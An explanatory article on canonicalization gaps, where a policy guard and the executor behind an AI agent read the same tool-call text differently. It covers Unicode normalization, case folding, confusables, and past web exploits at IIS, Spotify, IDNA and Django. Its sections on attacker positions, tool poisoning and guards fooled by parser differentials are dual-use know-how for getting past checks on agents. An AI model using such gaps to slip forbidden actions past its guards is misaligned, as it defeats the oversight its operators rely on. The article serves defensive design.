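# Canonicalization gaps between AI model outputs and the code that enforces policy on them

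## What is a canonicalization gap, and where can one open in an AI agent?

A canonicalization gap is a security failure in which a check and the component behind it interpret the same input differently, so the check approves one thing and the component does another. The check, called the guard, may be a program, a machine-learning model or a person. The component that acts on the approved input is the executor, such as a file system, command shell, browser or database. Security engineers have catalogued versions of this failure since at least 2006. It matters for AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools, because an agent's output is text that several programs interpret before it has any effect.

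### One thing, many spellings

Most things a computer can name have more than one name. Canonicalization means converting every accepted way of writing a thing into one standard, or canonical, form, so that a program can compare two names by comparing their bytes. In *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thaler (2013) calls this perhaps the most common way of comparing identifiers. Most of the trouble arises when systems don't meet the condition he attaches, that every party must agree on the same canonical form and use the same algorithm to reach it.

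A function f that canonicalizes should be idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing: f(f(x)) = f(x). For example, lower-casing English letters turns "Reports" into "reports" and leaves "reports" unchanged. Idempotence also allows a quick test of whether a string is already canonical, which is to apply f and check that the result is the same string.

Decoding often lacks this property. Decoding a doubly encoded text once gives a different result from decoding it twice. If a guard decodes once and the executor behind it decodes twice, the guard checks a different string from the one the executor uses.

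### The definition

Let x be an input, for example a string that a model has produced. Write g(x) for the guard's reading of x, e(x) for the executor's reading, and P for the policy, a rule that assigns "allow" or "deny" to each reading. A canonicalization gap exists at x when

P(g(x)) = allow while P(e(x)) = deny.

The same policy P appears on both sides, so the rule may be sound and the guard may apply it faithfully, but to the wrong reading. A gap also requires more than disagreement between the guard and the executor. If they read different file names and the policy permits both files, the disagreement does no harm. If they share a parser with a bug in it, then g(x) = e(x) and there is no gap, however strange the reading. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026), which studies canonicalization gaps in AI agents' tool calls, excludes such shared bugs from its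 threat model for that reason.

What must a guard do to avoid gaps altogether? Write V(x) for its verdict, so V(x) = P(g(x)). A sound check has to meet this condition:

if e(x) = e(y), then V(x) = V(y).

The guard must give the same verdict on strings that the executor treats as the same. If it allows x but denies y, and both lead to the same action, one of the verdicts is wrong. If the policy forbids the action, x is a gap. If the policy permits it, the guard has blocked a legitimate request by denying y.

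The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a guard that allows everything also meets it. The guard must also read at least one spelling of each action correctly. Let c be that spelling, the canonical one, so that g(c) = e(c). Then for any x with e(x) = e(c), the verdict is V(x) = V(c) = P(e(c)) = P(e(x)), and no gap remains. Canonicalizing before the check works for this reason, but only if the guard groups spellings the way the executor does.

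### A folder rule

Suppose an office assistant must never open anything in the folder "payroll". The guard that enforces this rule is case-sensitive, but the assistant runs on a computer whose file system ignores case, as Windows and macOS file systems usually do. When a request arrives for a file in "Payroll", the guard finds no match with "payroll" and allows the request. The file system treats both names as the same folder and opens the file.

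That folder's name has seven letters, each of which can be upper or lower case, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to write it, and the rule catches only one. Thaler warns that when a case-insensitive file system stores a resource, many paths lead to it, and comparisons often wrongly report that two paths are different. *Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists a real web server that restricted files by exact case although the underlying file system ignored case, so outsiders could read privileged files.

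If the rule instead lets the assistant open only the folder "reports", the same sloppy comparison blocks "Reports", which inconveniences the user. Thaler explains that a missed match at worst denies service when matches grant access, as with an allowlist, but gives access that should have been denied when matches block it, as with a denylist. A false match has the reverse effects, so an allowlist doesn't protect against a comparison that treats different names as the same. Thaler adds that the designers of web addresses intended matches to grant access, which makes denylists of web addresses questionable from the start.

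The fix for the folder rule is to apply the file system's own case conversion to both the rule and the request before comparing them. Lower-casing is enough for English letters, but the rest of Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character in every script, requires considerably more.

### The path of a model's output

The folder example has only one guard and one executor, but an agent has a longer chain of programs, each of which reads the output separately.

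1. The model produces tokens, numbered chunks of text, and a decoder turns them into characters. Many token sequences decode to the same characters. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds for a two-word greeting, of which only one is canonical, namely the sequence that the tokenizer itself would produce from that text. Models give the others some probability too. A check that works on tokens and a check that works on characters therefore have different inputs, even at this first step.

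2. The model provider's software reads the characters and picks out a tool call, a request to run a named function with certain arguments. The arguments are usually in JSON, a common text format for structured data. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, describes a response that contains the function's name and "JSON-encoded arguments". In the guide's examples, the developer's application parses that text again before it runs the function.

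3. Gateways that translate between providers' formats may parse the call and write it out anew. So may the client library and the agent framework, which often also compare the arguments with the tool's schema, the declared list of fields and their types.

4. The guard reads the call and decides. It can be a permission check inside the framework, a gateway that applies policy, a filter against data leaks or a person clicking "approve". Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out that a person sees the call as one particular component parsed it, and so inherits that component's reading.

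5. The executor decodes the arguments into its own data structure. JSON leaves some choices to each parser, so this reading can differ from the guard's even when both programs follow the standard.

6. The tool frequently inserts the arguments into something else, such as a shell command, a file path or a database query, which yet another program then interprets.

The last step can itself involve several smaller ones. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count five hops between a command that a model emits and the program that finally runs: the tool's serialization, a wrapper on the host machine, the shell, the operating system's process interface and the target program's own parser. At each hop, one side writes the call out and the other parses it. They define "intent-execution correspondence" as a match between the executed action and the action that the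 emitted call denotes, and they measured how often it fails in ordinary work. Their main corpus is 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

Even with no attacker present, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. Fixing one faulty hop can also expose failures at the next. On a path with two faulty hops, 38 of the 69 failures that the path caused appeared only after the researchers had fixed the first hop.

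These figures come from six developers at one company, all on Windows, so rates elsewhere could be quite different. They also measure reliability rather than policy enforcement. An altered call becomes a canonicalization gap only if a guard approved it before the alteration and would have refused the altered version. But the figures do show that the readings diverge in practice, even when nobody is trying to cause it.

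Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz conclude that any guard that checks tool calls is only as sound as the agreement between its parser and the executor's. Testing either parser alone won't reveal a mismatch, because each behaves as documented. The audit log won't reveal it either if it stores the guard's parsed version of a call, because a later reviewer will see a harmless call marked as approved.

### Who can exploit the disagreement

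An attacker needs to get suitable text to both the guard and the executor. How hard that is depends on the attacker's position, and Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz distinguish three.

The content attacker writes something that the model reads, such as a web page, a shared document or a response from an online service. This position is the easiest to obtain, since anyone can publish a web page. It is also the most constrained, because the attacker's text reaches a tool call only if the model copies it there, and the model may rewrite, decode or shorten it, or refuse.

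The tool-server attacker runs or has compromised a server that offers tools to the agent, typically over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The attacker writes the tool's description and its schema, which determines which fields a guard's validator will accept. An attacker can realistically gain this position. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites a study that found tool poisoning, an attack carried in a server's declarations about its tools, in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers.

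The on-path attacker controls a component between the model provider and the agent, such as a gateway, a router that resells access to models, or a proxy. This attacker edits the call directly, so they don't need to manipulate the model. The hard part is gaining control of a component late enough on the path, because later components that parse the call and write it out again will remove some of the disagreements.

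An attacker can hold more than one position, for instance by publishing an imitation of a well-known tool and also planting a note that the agent will read. An attack that works from one position may fail completely from another, so a claim that agents are vulnerable to some disagreement means little unless it specifies the attacker's position.

### Where the standard catalogue puts it

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of recurring types of software flaw. Three of its entries cover most canonicalization gaps.

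CWE-180, MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, describes a product that validates input before canonicalizing it and so misses data that becomes invalid once canonicalized. In MITRE's example, a program checks whether a path begins with a permitted folder, and only then resolves the parts of the path that mean "go up one level". The remedy is to decode and canonicalize first, validate second, and never decode the same input twice. *Canonicalize Input Before Validating*, a coding rule from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), applies this remedy to Python and adds that the choice of Unicode normalization matters as well as its timing.

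CWE-178 is the case-sensitivity entry that covers the folder rule. MITRE recommends canonicalizing, and also not basing decisions on a resource's name if the resource can have alternate names. CWE-176, *Improper Handling of Unicode Encoding*, is the vaguest of the three MITRE entries. It covers products that do not properly handle input containing Unicode encoding. It belongs to the wider class of encoding errors and repeats the advice about order and double decoding.

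These entries describe a flaw in "the product", but in an agent the flaw may not belong to any single product. A guard can canonicalize input before validating it, as CWE-180 advises, and still have a gap because the executor comes from another team and uses a different canonical form. A fourth entry, MITRE's CWE-436 (*Interpretation Conflict*), fits that situation better. It covers two products that handle the same input differently, so that one acts incorrectly based on a wrong assumption about the other. It is broader than a canonicalization gap because it requires no guard or policy. Researchers also use "parser differential" for any case in which two programs interpret the same bytes differently.

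### Failures that look similar

Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, to change what the model does. The result is a bad tool call in plain form, which a guard with the right policy can read correctly and refuse. With a canonicalization gap, the model may have behaved exactly as its user wished, and there may be no malicious instruction to find. A content attacker might combine the two by using injected instructions to get awkward text into a call. They still need separate fixes, because a model that resisted every injection would not reduce the difference between g and e.

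Paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the meaning. Thaler's example is "color" and "colour", which people regard as the same word but computers treat as different. He warns that generating such equivalents by algorithm could produce false matches and so weaken security. If a filter forbids one phrase and misses a rewording of it, the guard and the executor have both parsed the reworded text correctly, but the policy was too narrow. The same is true of a rule that bans one command for deleting files but omits another, so better parsing won't help in either case.

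The flaw closest to a canonicalization gap is the race between check and use, which MITRE lists as CWE-367, *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*. In this race, a program checks a resource, the resource changes, and the program then acts on the old check. Agents are prone to it because the model's processing between tool calls leaves time for the resource to change. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) labelled 66 realistic agent tasks by hand and found a possible race in 56. When they combined pairs of vulnerable calls into single operations, the average time between check and use in one test environment fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

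That helps against a race, in which the world changes while the reading can stay the same. It does nothing about a canonicalization gap, which would remain even with no delay because the same bytes are interpreted differently. A checksum that would expose a swapped file will therefore still match.

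## How do Unicode normalization and case folding make different strings equal?

Lower-casing fixed the folder rule because the folder had an English name. Other names need more than lower-casing, because Unicode often has several ways to represent the same visible character.

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, an integer from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal (base 16). Engineers write it with the prefix "U+", so capital A is U+0041. The range contains 1,114,112 code points, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 17.0 Release Announcement* (2025) gives a total of 159,801 characters.

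An encoding turns code points into bytes. The most common is UTF-8, which 98.3% of websites used in 2024, according to *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025). UTF-8 uses one byte for A, two for £, three for € and four for the double-struck A used in mathematics. A font then supplies the glyph, the shape that a reader sees.

The letter Å shows how one glyph can have several encodings:

- U+00C5 is the whole letter as a single code point. Its UTF-8 bytes are C3 85.
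- U+0041 followed by U+030A is a capital A and a "combining" ring that attaches to the letter before it. The bytes are 41 CC 8A.
- U+212B is the angstrom sign, a unit symbol. The bytes are E2 84 AB.

All three strings look like the same letter to a reader, but a program that compares bytes treats them as different. Some of this duplication is deliberate. The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* explain that the designers often included duplicate characters so that text from older character sets could be converted to Unicode and back without loss.

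The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, a chapter of the core standard, allows programs to treat the three spellings of Å as different. It only forbids a program to assume that other programs will do the same. A program may also replace one spelling with another and still claim to have left the text's interpretation unmodified. So a guard that distinguishes the spellings, an executor that merges them, and a component between them that changes the bytes by replacing one spelling with another can all conform to Unicode.

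### Four normal forms

Normalization rewrites equivalent strings into one agreed form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same, like the three spellings of Å. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers characters that may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9, or a non-breaking space and an ordinary space.

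Normalization first decomposes every character as far as possible, repeating the step when the resulting parts can themselves be decomposed. It then sorts the combining marks after each letter by the class number Unicode assigns to each mark. NFD and NFKD stop there, while NFC and NFKC then recombine letters and marks into single code points where the standard allows it. The K in NFKD and NFKC stands for compatibility and means that the first step also decomposes compatibility characters.

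| Original character | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å (U+00C5) | A + ring (U+0041 U+030A) | Å (U+00C5) | A + ring (U+0041 U+030A) | Å (U+00C5) |
| "fi" ligature (U+FB01) | unchanged | unchanged | f + i (U+0066 U+0069) | f + i (U+0066 U+0069) |
| Full-width A (U+FF21) | unchanged | unchanged | A (U+0041) | A (U+0041) |
| Kelvin sign (U+212A) | K (U+004B) | K (U+004B) | K (U+004B) | K (U+004B) |

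The ligature and the full-width letter, a wide form used alongside East Asian characters, change only under the K forms. The Kelvin sign is canonically equivalent to the letter K, so all four forms replace it with that letter.

Sorting the marks removes differences that no reader could see. A D with a dot above and a dot below normalizes to the same string whichever dot the writer typed first. But normalization preserves the order of a macron and a grave accent on an E, because both marks sit above the letter and their order changes how they stack.

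All four forms are idempotent, and any chain of normalizations reduces to a single one, which is a K form if any step was a K form and a composed form if the last step was. But joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized. For example, if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining circumflex, NFC would merge those two characters into "â". A tool that inserts a normalized argument into a longer command or path can therefore produce unnormalized text.

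All four normalization forms leave ASCII text (the 128 basic characters used for English) unchanged. A test suite that contains only ASCII text therefore can't detect that a program has skipped normalization.

### When NFKC erases too much

NFKC can change the meaning of text, although it looks attractive for security because it merges the most spellings. The Unicode Consortium warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For example, NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. It turns ¼ into a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so 1¼ then reads as eleven quarters. Mathematicians use bold, double-struck and Fraktur letters for different objects in the same formula, but NFKC reduces them all to plain letters, and the originals can't be identified from the output.

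Because NFKC merges distinct strings, it can also cause access errors when a guard applies it but the file system behind the guard doesn't. The guard treats "reports" in full-width letters as the permitted folder "reports", but the file system can hold separate folders with those names, so permission for one also grants access to the other. This is the false match that makes an allowlist unsafe in Thaler's analysis.

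The Unicode Consortium compares the K forms (NFKC and NFKD) to upper- and lower-casing, because both are useful for finding the core meaning of a text but aren't always appropriate changes to it. It considers the K forms safer where the set of characters is already restricted, as in identifiers such as user names. The Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2026) puts characters that can't occur in NFKC text on its restricted list for identifiers. A system that follows that list can refuse a name containing one of these characters and ask for another, instead of silently converting it.

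Rejecting strings that aren't normalized also takes little computation. Unicode's data files mark each code point "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each normal form, so a program can usually tell whether a string is normalized in one pass. It needs the full procedure only when the result is "maybe".

### Upper case, lower case and folded case

Normalization does not change case, so "Reports" and "reports" remain different in all four normalization forms. Unicode handles case with two other operations, case mapping and case folding. Case mapping converts text to upper, lower or title case for people to read. Case folding converts text only for comparison, and strings that differ only in case become identical after folding.

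Lower-casing and case folding often give the same result, so it's easy to use one where the other belongs. They differ on the German letter ß. In an example from UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding*, a developers' reference page, lower-casing "Straße" in Python gives "straße", but folding it gives "strasse". The upper-case form is "STRASSE", so a comparison has to treat ß and "ss" as equal to match the word with its upper-case form. The folded string is one letter longer than the original, so a program that finds a match at a certain position in the folded text can't assume that the same position in the original holds the same letter.

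Case folding doesn't always produce lower case. When Unicode 8.0 added lower-case Cherokee letters, the Consortium had already promised never to change how the existing capitals fold, so the new letters fold to capitals.

The Unicode standard defines more than one kind of case-insensitive matching. Full case folding can map one code point to several, while simple case folding, which some applications use for compatibility with older definitions, always maps one code point to one. The words "heiß" and "heiss" therefore match under full folding but not under simple folding.

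Case conversion also depends on language. Turkish has a dotted and a dotless i, each with its own capital, so the lower case of I is ı (U+0131) and the capital of i is İ (U+0130). A program that lower-cases "TITLE" under Turkish settings gets "tıtle", which doesn't equal "title". The same code can therefore allow a request on one computer and refuse it on another. Both results conform to the standard, because the Unicode Consortium permits language-specific adjustments to its default rules. Django, a framework for building websites, had to repair its password-reset form because of differences in case comparison.

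### The order of operations

A comparison that ignores both case and how code points represent a character has to fold and normalize, and each operation can undo the other's result. Folding Å stored as a single code point gives å as a single code point, while folding Å stored as "A" plus a combining ring gives "a" plus a combining ring. The results are equivalent but their bytes differ, so the program must normalize after folding.

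One round of case folding followed by NFKC, f(x) = NFKC(fold(x)), isn't enough for compatibility characters. For example, let x be the mathematical bold capital A (U+1D400). Unicode gives this character no lowercase mapping, although a bold small a exists.

1. Folding leaves the bold A unchanged, and NFKC turns it into a plain capital A. So f(x) = "A".
2. On a second pass, folding turns the plain A into "a", and NFKC leaves that alone. So f(f(x)) = "a".

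Normalization and case folding are each idempotent, but their combination isn't. If a guard applies the combination once and the executor applies it twice, the guard can check "A" while the executor uses "a", as with double decoding. This kind of failure let people take over Spotify accounts.

Reversing the order helps with the bold A, since NFKC followed by folding yields "a" at once. It isn't a general cure, because folding can leave the text unnormalized. The Consortium's definition of a compatibility match that ignores case therefore runs the cycle twice. Two strings x and y match if h(x) = h(y), where

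h(x) = NFKD(fold(NFKD(fold(NFD(x))))).

The Unicode Standard gives the example of a single character that shows the unit MHz in a small square. Normalization turns it into separate letters, including a capital M and a capital H that still need case folding, so the string has to go through folding and normalization twice. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) describes a string comparison library with this double cycle built in, so that users can't put the steps in the wrong order.

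The innermost NFD is redundant for nearly all text. It is needed for the Greek iota subscript (U+0345), a mark that case folding turns into a full letter. After folding, normalization can no longer reorder it with the accents around it. UnicodeFYI recommends a shorter method for comparing users' text, case folding followed by NFC. That method misses some equivalent Greek spellings and doesn't merge compatibility characters, such as full-width letters, with their ordinary forms.

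For identifiers, the Unicode Consortium provides a mapping called NFKC_Casefold, which precomputes the result of repeated normalization and case folding for each character. It also deletes a class of invisible characters, which plain NFKC keeps.

### What normalization leaves alone

The Latin letter a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) look identical in most fonts, but they are separate characters from different alphabets, so no normal form merges them. Unicode calls such pairs confusables. They matter most when a person does the checking, because someone approving a tool call sees glyphs and often can't tell which code points the tool will receive.

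To detect confusables, UTS #39 defines a separate comparison based on a "skeleton". In its basic form a program computes the skeleton of a string in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove the invisible characters that Unicode lists as "default ignorable".
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, a character or sequence chosen to represent everything that looks like it.
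4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The prototype of the digit 1 is a lowercase l, so "file1" and "filel" have the same skeleton, "filel". For text that mixes writing directions, such as English with Hebrew, the program puts the characters in display order before computing the skeleton.

Mixed scripts are a useful warning sign, but some lookalikes use only one script. The word "scope", for example, has a lookalike written entirely in Cyrillic, which passes any test for mixed scripts. The Unicode Consortium cautions that its method for detecting whole-script lookalikes will also flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words.

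Skeletons are suitable for raising an alarm but not for deciding what a name refers to. If a guard granted access by skeleton, permission for "file1" would also cover "filel", which ordinary file systems treat as a separate file. Skeletons can also disagree with normalization. The developer blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, counts about 6,565 entries in the table of prototypes and 31 conflicts with NFKC. For example, NFKC turns the old "long s" (ſ) into s, which is what it means, while the table maps it to f, which it looks like.

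Some programs treat lookalikes as equal without documenting it. Moe and Roald compared tools that score automatic transcriptions against the correct text, using 378 scanned pages. Dinglehopper reported a character error rate of 18.2%, while Stringalign reported 21.2%. Different averaging methods explained a little of the gap, but the main cause was an undocumented list of confusables that Dinglehopper counted as equal. When they applied the same list in Stringalign, the two tools' character scores agreed on every page. Even without an attacker, users of the two tools would have had different ideas of which strings were the same.

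Invisible characters are harder to deal with because many of them are needed for text to be read or displayed correctly. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner inside one word changes its meaning from "names of" to "a letter". The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner to display properly. Emoji use joiners too. Di Cristofaro breaks the emoji of a woman juggling, with medium skin tone, into five code points, two of them invisible. All four Unicode normalization forms keep these characters.

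A guard that deletes all joiners would damage Persian text, but keeping them all would let two identical-looking names coexist. For identifiers, the standard profile in UTS #39 restricts joiners, though an application may allow them in specific letter contexts where they usually change how the text looks. Even in those contexts, most of the allowed Tamil sequences look the same with and without the joiner.

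Other code points never represent useful text at all. Bray and Hoffman, in *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, an internet standard from 2025 also known as RFC 9839, call three groups "problematic":

- 2,048 surrogates, which have a meaning only in pairs within an encoding called UTF-16
- noncharacters, which Unicode sets aside and does not intend for exchange between systems
- most of the old control codes, apart from tab, newline and carriage return

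JSON, the usual format for a tool call's arguments, permits all of these code points, including lone surrogates, which UTF-8 cannot validly represent. Bray and Hoffman note that software handles lone surrogates unpredictably, and that behavior can differ even between functions in the same programming language. Some JSON libraries accept them without an error and then produce malformed UTF-8.

Bray and Hoffman recommend rejecting input that contains problematic code points or replacing each one with a visible placeholder. Silently deleting them is a known security risk, because a deletion made after a check can join two harmless fragments into a word that the check would have blocked. The RFC also names three increasingly strict subsets that a data format can adopt. "Unicode Scalars" excludes only the surrogates, "XML Characters" also excludes 29 of the old control codes and two noncharacters,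 and "Unicode Assignables" excludes all the problematic code points. Bray and Hoffman describe this as a low bar, and even the strictest subset allows confusables and joiners.

### Versions and file systems

Two programs that follow the same rules can still produce different results if they use different versions of Unicode's tables. Unicode now publishes a major version every year, and software takes time to adopt it. Version 17.0 added 4,803 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium. On October 27, the Unicode Consortium (2026) released version 79 of ICU, a widely used library for handling international text, with support for Unicode 18. Programs that still use an older ICU treat the characters added in Unicode 18 as unassigned.

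Since Unicode 4.1, the Consortium has guaranteed that a string normalizes to the same result in every version that assigns all its characters. An older library lacks the data to reorder a new mark or decompose a new letter, so it leaves both unchanged. A string that counts as normalized in the old program may therefore not count as normalized in a new one. Skeletons have no such guarantee, and the Consortium tells developers to recompute stored skeletons after every upgrade.

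Stable rules don't prevent faulty implementations. Before Unicode 4.1, an error in the specification led some programs to normalize certain rare sequences in a way that wasn't idempotent. Unicode 16.0 added characters in three scripts that can combine with the character before them in a way no earlier character did. The algorithm stayed the same, but libraries that use shortcuts may normalize these characters incorrectly.

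One protection is to reject characters that the normalization tables don't cover. The Unicode Consortium defines a stricter normalization process that stops with an error at any unassigned character, and normalizing its output again under any version of Unicode never changes it. Bray and Hoffman, however, consider it usually bad practice for data formats to exclude unassigned code points, because new versions of Unicode keep assigning them. A message format should accept characters added in later versions, but a guard that compares names has good reason to reject a character it can't normalize.

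File systems differ in whether they normalize names. HFS+, an older Apple file system, stores names in NFD, according to UnicodeFYI, whereas ext4, a common Linux file system, compares the bytes it receives by default. The one-part and two-part spellings of "Å" therefore name one file on HFS+ but can name two on ext4. A guard that compares bytes will miss a forbidden file on HFS+ if the request uses the other spelling, and a guard that compares NFC forms can treat two different files on ext4 as the same file.

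## What did web security learn from checks made too early?

A program creates a security problem when it checks one form of a name and then uses another. Web software has had this flaw for more than 25 years. Vendors' advisories are the best record of it because they usually describe the form the check read, the form the system then used, the possible harm and how the fix worked.

### A web server that left its own folders

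A web server should open only files inside its web folders, whatever address a visitor requests. In October 2000, Microsoft (2000) warned in bulletin MS00-078 that versions 4.0 and 5.0 of its web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), could fail to do so because of a "canonicalization error". The server accepted a certain kind of malformed address as an ordinary request and could then open a file anywhere on the drive that held the web folders.

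Default settings made this much worse. IIS handled requests from anonymous visitors under an account with few rights inside the web folders. But that account also belonged to the Windows groups Everyone and Users, which could run most operating system commands by default. A visitor who got outside the web folders could therefore delete data, or upload a program and run it.

The flaw didn't override the permissions on individual files, so attackers still couldn't open files reserved for administrators. It also didn't give them access to other drives, and Microsoft's security checklists recommended putting the web folders on their own drive. That precaution doesn't depend on the server interpreting addresses correctly.

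Microsoft's patch made the server treat the malformed address as invalid without trying to interpret it. Many customers already had the patch because Microsoft had released it in August for a different canonicalization flaw, before learning of this one.

Administrators could also find past break-ins by searching the server's log. Microsoft told them to look for successful requests that contained the sequence for "go up one level", since no such request should succeed. The search worked because the log recorded that sequence in readable form. A log that kept only a harmless-looking version of each request, as some agents' audit logs may, would have hidden the break-ins.

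### A name function that needed two passes

Spotify lets people choose user names in many scripts. In 2013 it described how this had once let strangers take over accounts. A user wrote on the support forum that he and a friend could do it. The forum's manager challenged him to try it on the manager's own account, and within minutes that account had a new playlist and a new password.

Spotify kept two versions of every username. The verbatim name was what the user had typed, and the canonical name was a converted version that had to be unique. If one person had registered "MaryJones", nobody else could register "maryjones", because both had the same canonical name.

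Spotify did the conversion with a function from Twisted, a Python framework for network services. The function followed nodeprep, a set of rules for user names in the chat protocol XMPP. According to the nodeprep specification, the conversion is idempotent. Spotify's services relied on this, since a service could convert a name it received without knowing whether another service had already converted it.

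For some names the function, f, was not idempotent. If x was a word in certain unusual characters, f(x) was the word in plain capitals and f(f(x)) was the word in lower case. The bold capital A behaves the same way under case folding and NFKC. If somebody already owned the lower-case name, the number of conversions decided which account the software would use:

1. At registration, the software converted x once. No account had the canonical name f(x), so it created one.
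2. When the new user asked to reset the password, the software again converted x once. It emailed a reset link to the address registered for f(x), which was the new user's own.
3. When the new user followed the link, the software converted the name that it had already converted. The result was f(f(x)), and the new password went to the account that somebody else owned.

The emailed link was the check, since only an account's owner should be able to receive it. It showed that the person owned account f(x), but the system then changed the password of account f(f(x)).

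Spotify traced the fault to a missing check that names contained only characters from Unicode 3.2, an early version of the standard. Its engineers found that the specification allows for names that need several rounds of conversion before they stop changing. It supplies tables of the final results, so that one pass is enough, but the tables cover only Unicode 3.2, and the names in the attack used characters from outside it. The specification requires a check that the output is admissible but doesn't mention one on the input.

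Twisted had once caught such names by accident. It relied on a module in Python's standard library for information about characters, and with Python 2.4 that module made Twisted stop with an error at any character outside Unicode 3.2. With Python 2.5 the error disappeared, and the function returned a wrong answer instead. Spotify learned only while writing its account, when it checked with Twisted's developers, that upgrading Python had removed this safeguard.

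The first response was to stop creating accounts altogether. A few hours later Spotify reopened registration with a temporary rule, which accepted a name x only if

f(x) = x.

This rule is safe but strict, since it refuses every name that contains a capital letter. The permanent repair was a small wrapper that runs the old function twice and accepts x only if

f(f(x)) = f(x).

"MaryJones" passes this test because the first pass gives "maryjones" and the second doesn't change it. One extra pass is enough, because if f leaves f(x) unchanged once, it will do so however many more times a service applies it.

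The wrapper rejects inputs that the function handles incorrectly, but leaves the function itself unchanged. Several of Spotify's databases identified accounts by canonical name, so changing how those names were computed would have taken a lot of work. With the wrapper, Spotify also didn't have to list every character in Unicode 3.2. The clean-up was easy too, because the attackers' accounts had incorrect canonical names, which led the engineers to the handful of hijacked accounts. Twisted fixed its own function in version 11.0.0.

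In its write-up, Spotify mentions no change to the reset procedure, which had identified an account by converting a name a second time. Django's developers later addressed that part of the problem in Django.

### Host names that change on the way to the network

DNS, the internet's system for looking up host names, was built for ASCII. Since 2003, the IDNA standard has given each international name a Unicode form for people to read and an ASCII form for the lookup. A program produces the ASCII form by applying NFKC normalization and then encoding any remaining non-ASCII characters as ASCII. For example, "fiskmås.net" becomes "xn--fiskms-mua.net".

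*Host/Split* (Birch, 2019) describes how NFKC turns a few characters into text that includes a slash or another sign with a special meaning in a web address. A slash marks the end of the host name, so what looked like one long host name in Unicode can become a shorter host name followed by a path. Birch found that many programs ran their security checks on the Unicode form but then sent the request to the host in the ASCII form, which could belong to somebody else.

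The most serious harm Birch describes involves OAuth, a protocol that lets one website give another limited access to a user's account. The login server checks the return address against an allowlist, then sends the browser back to the requesting site with a secret code. Many early versions accepted any address under a trusted domain. An attacker could craft an address that passed the check but made Microsoft's Edge and Internet Explorer browsers deliver the code to a different host. Birch also found similar vulnerabilities in .NET, Python, Java, Office 365 and Gmail. In Office 365, an unrelated bug that encoded some responses twice happened to block the attack.

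Birch advises programs to convert every host name to ASCII before making any security decision about it. IDNA also has an optional setting that makes the conversion fail if the result contains anything except letters, digits, hyphens and full stops. The setting prevents this flaw entirely, but it rejects host names with underscores, which are common on companies' internal networks.

The choice of standard also matters. IDNA exists in an older version, a newer version, and a combination of the newer one with a Unicode compatibility standard. Of the three, only the newer version forbids the characters that turn into punctuation, but it is also the only one that allows invisible joiners in some contexts. Birch found that some programs failed to apply those restrictions when converting from ASCII back to Unicode. Gmail verified a sender's host in its ASCII form but displayed the Unicode form,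 in which an invisible joiner made one host look exactly like another. The original standard already included a check that converts the displayed name back to ASCII and reports an error if the result differs from the starting ASCII, but some programs had left it out.

Python's urlsplit function, which divides a web address into its parts, didn't normalize the address, so it could report a different host from the one a browser would contact. Applications that chose stored passwords or cookies by host could then send them to the wrong place. A March 2019 change made urlsplit raise an error if NFKC would add any of five separators to the part of the address that contains the host (Dower, 2019). The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-9636 in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list.

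The function still doesn't normalize addresses itself. Dower leaves that to the application, which can apply NFKC or convert the address to ASCII before splitting it. He also limited the error to changes that affect where urlsplit finds the host or that remove a user name and password from in front of it. Normalization might change a host name in other ways, so an application that compares host names must still convert them first.

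Unicode accounts for only some of the disagreement about web addresses. Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022), in *Equivocal URLs*, compared widely used parsers and found thousands of differences, which they group into seven pitfalls. Every parser departed from the standards somewhere. In the worst cases, two programs with different parsers would contact different hosts for the same address. The researchers also used such addresses to evade Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, which identify malicious links. The number of differences doesn't show how many change the host, but even one that does makes a guard that checks hosts unsafe. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the libraries' designers, who preferred accepting irregular addresses to following the standards strictly.

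### A reset link sent to the address on the form

In the cases so far, the check treated two values as different, or as harmless, and a later step treated them as the same. In Django's password-reset flaw, CVE-2019-19844, the lookup instead treated two email addresses as the same when the mail system treated them as different.

Django's password reset form looked up accounts by email address, ignoring case, which is sensible because people are careless about capitals. But some distinct Unicode characters become the same after case conversion, and some databases have comparison rules that treat still more characters as equal. An attacker who knew a user's address could therefore register a different email address that matched it and enter that one in the form. Django then found the user's account and sent a valid reset link for it to the attacker's address.

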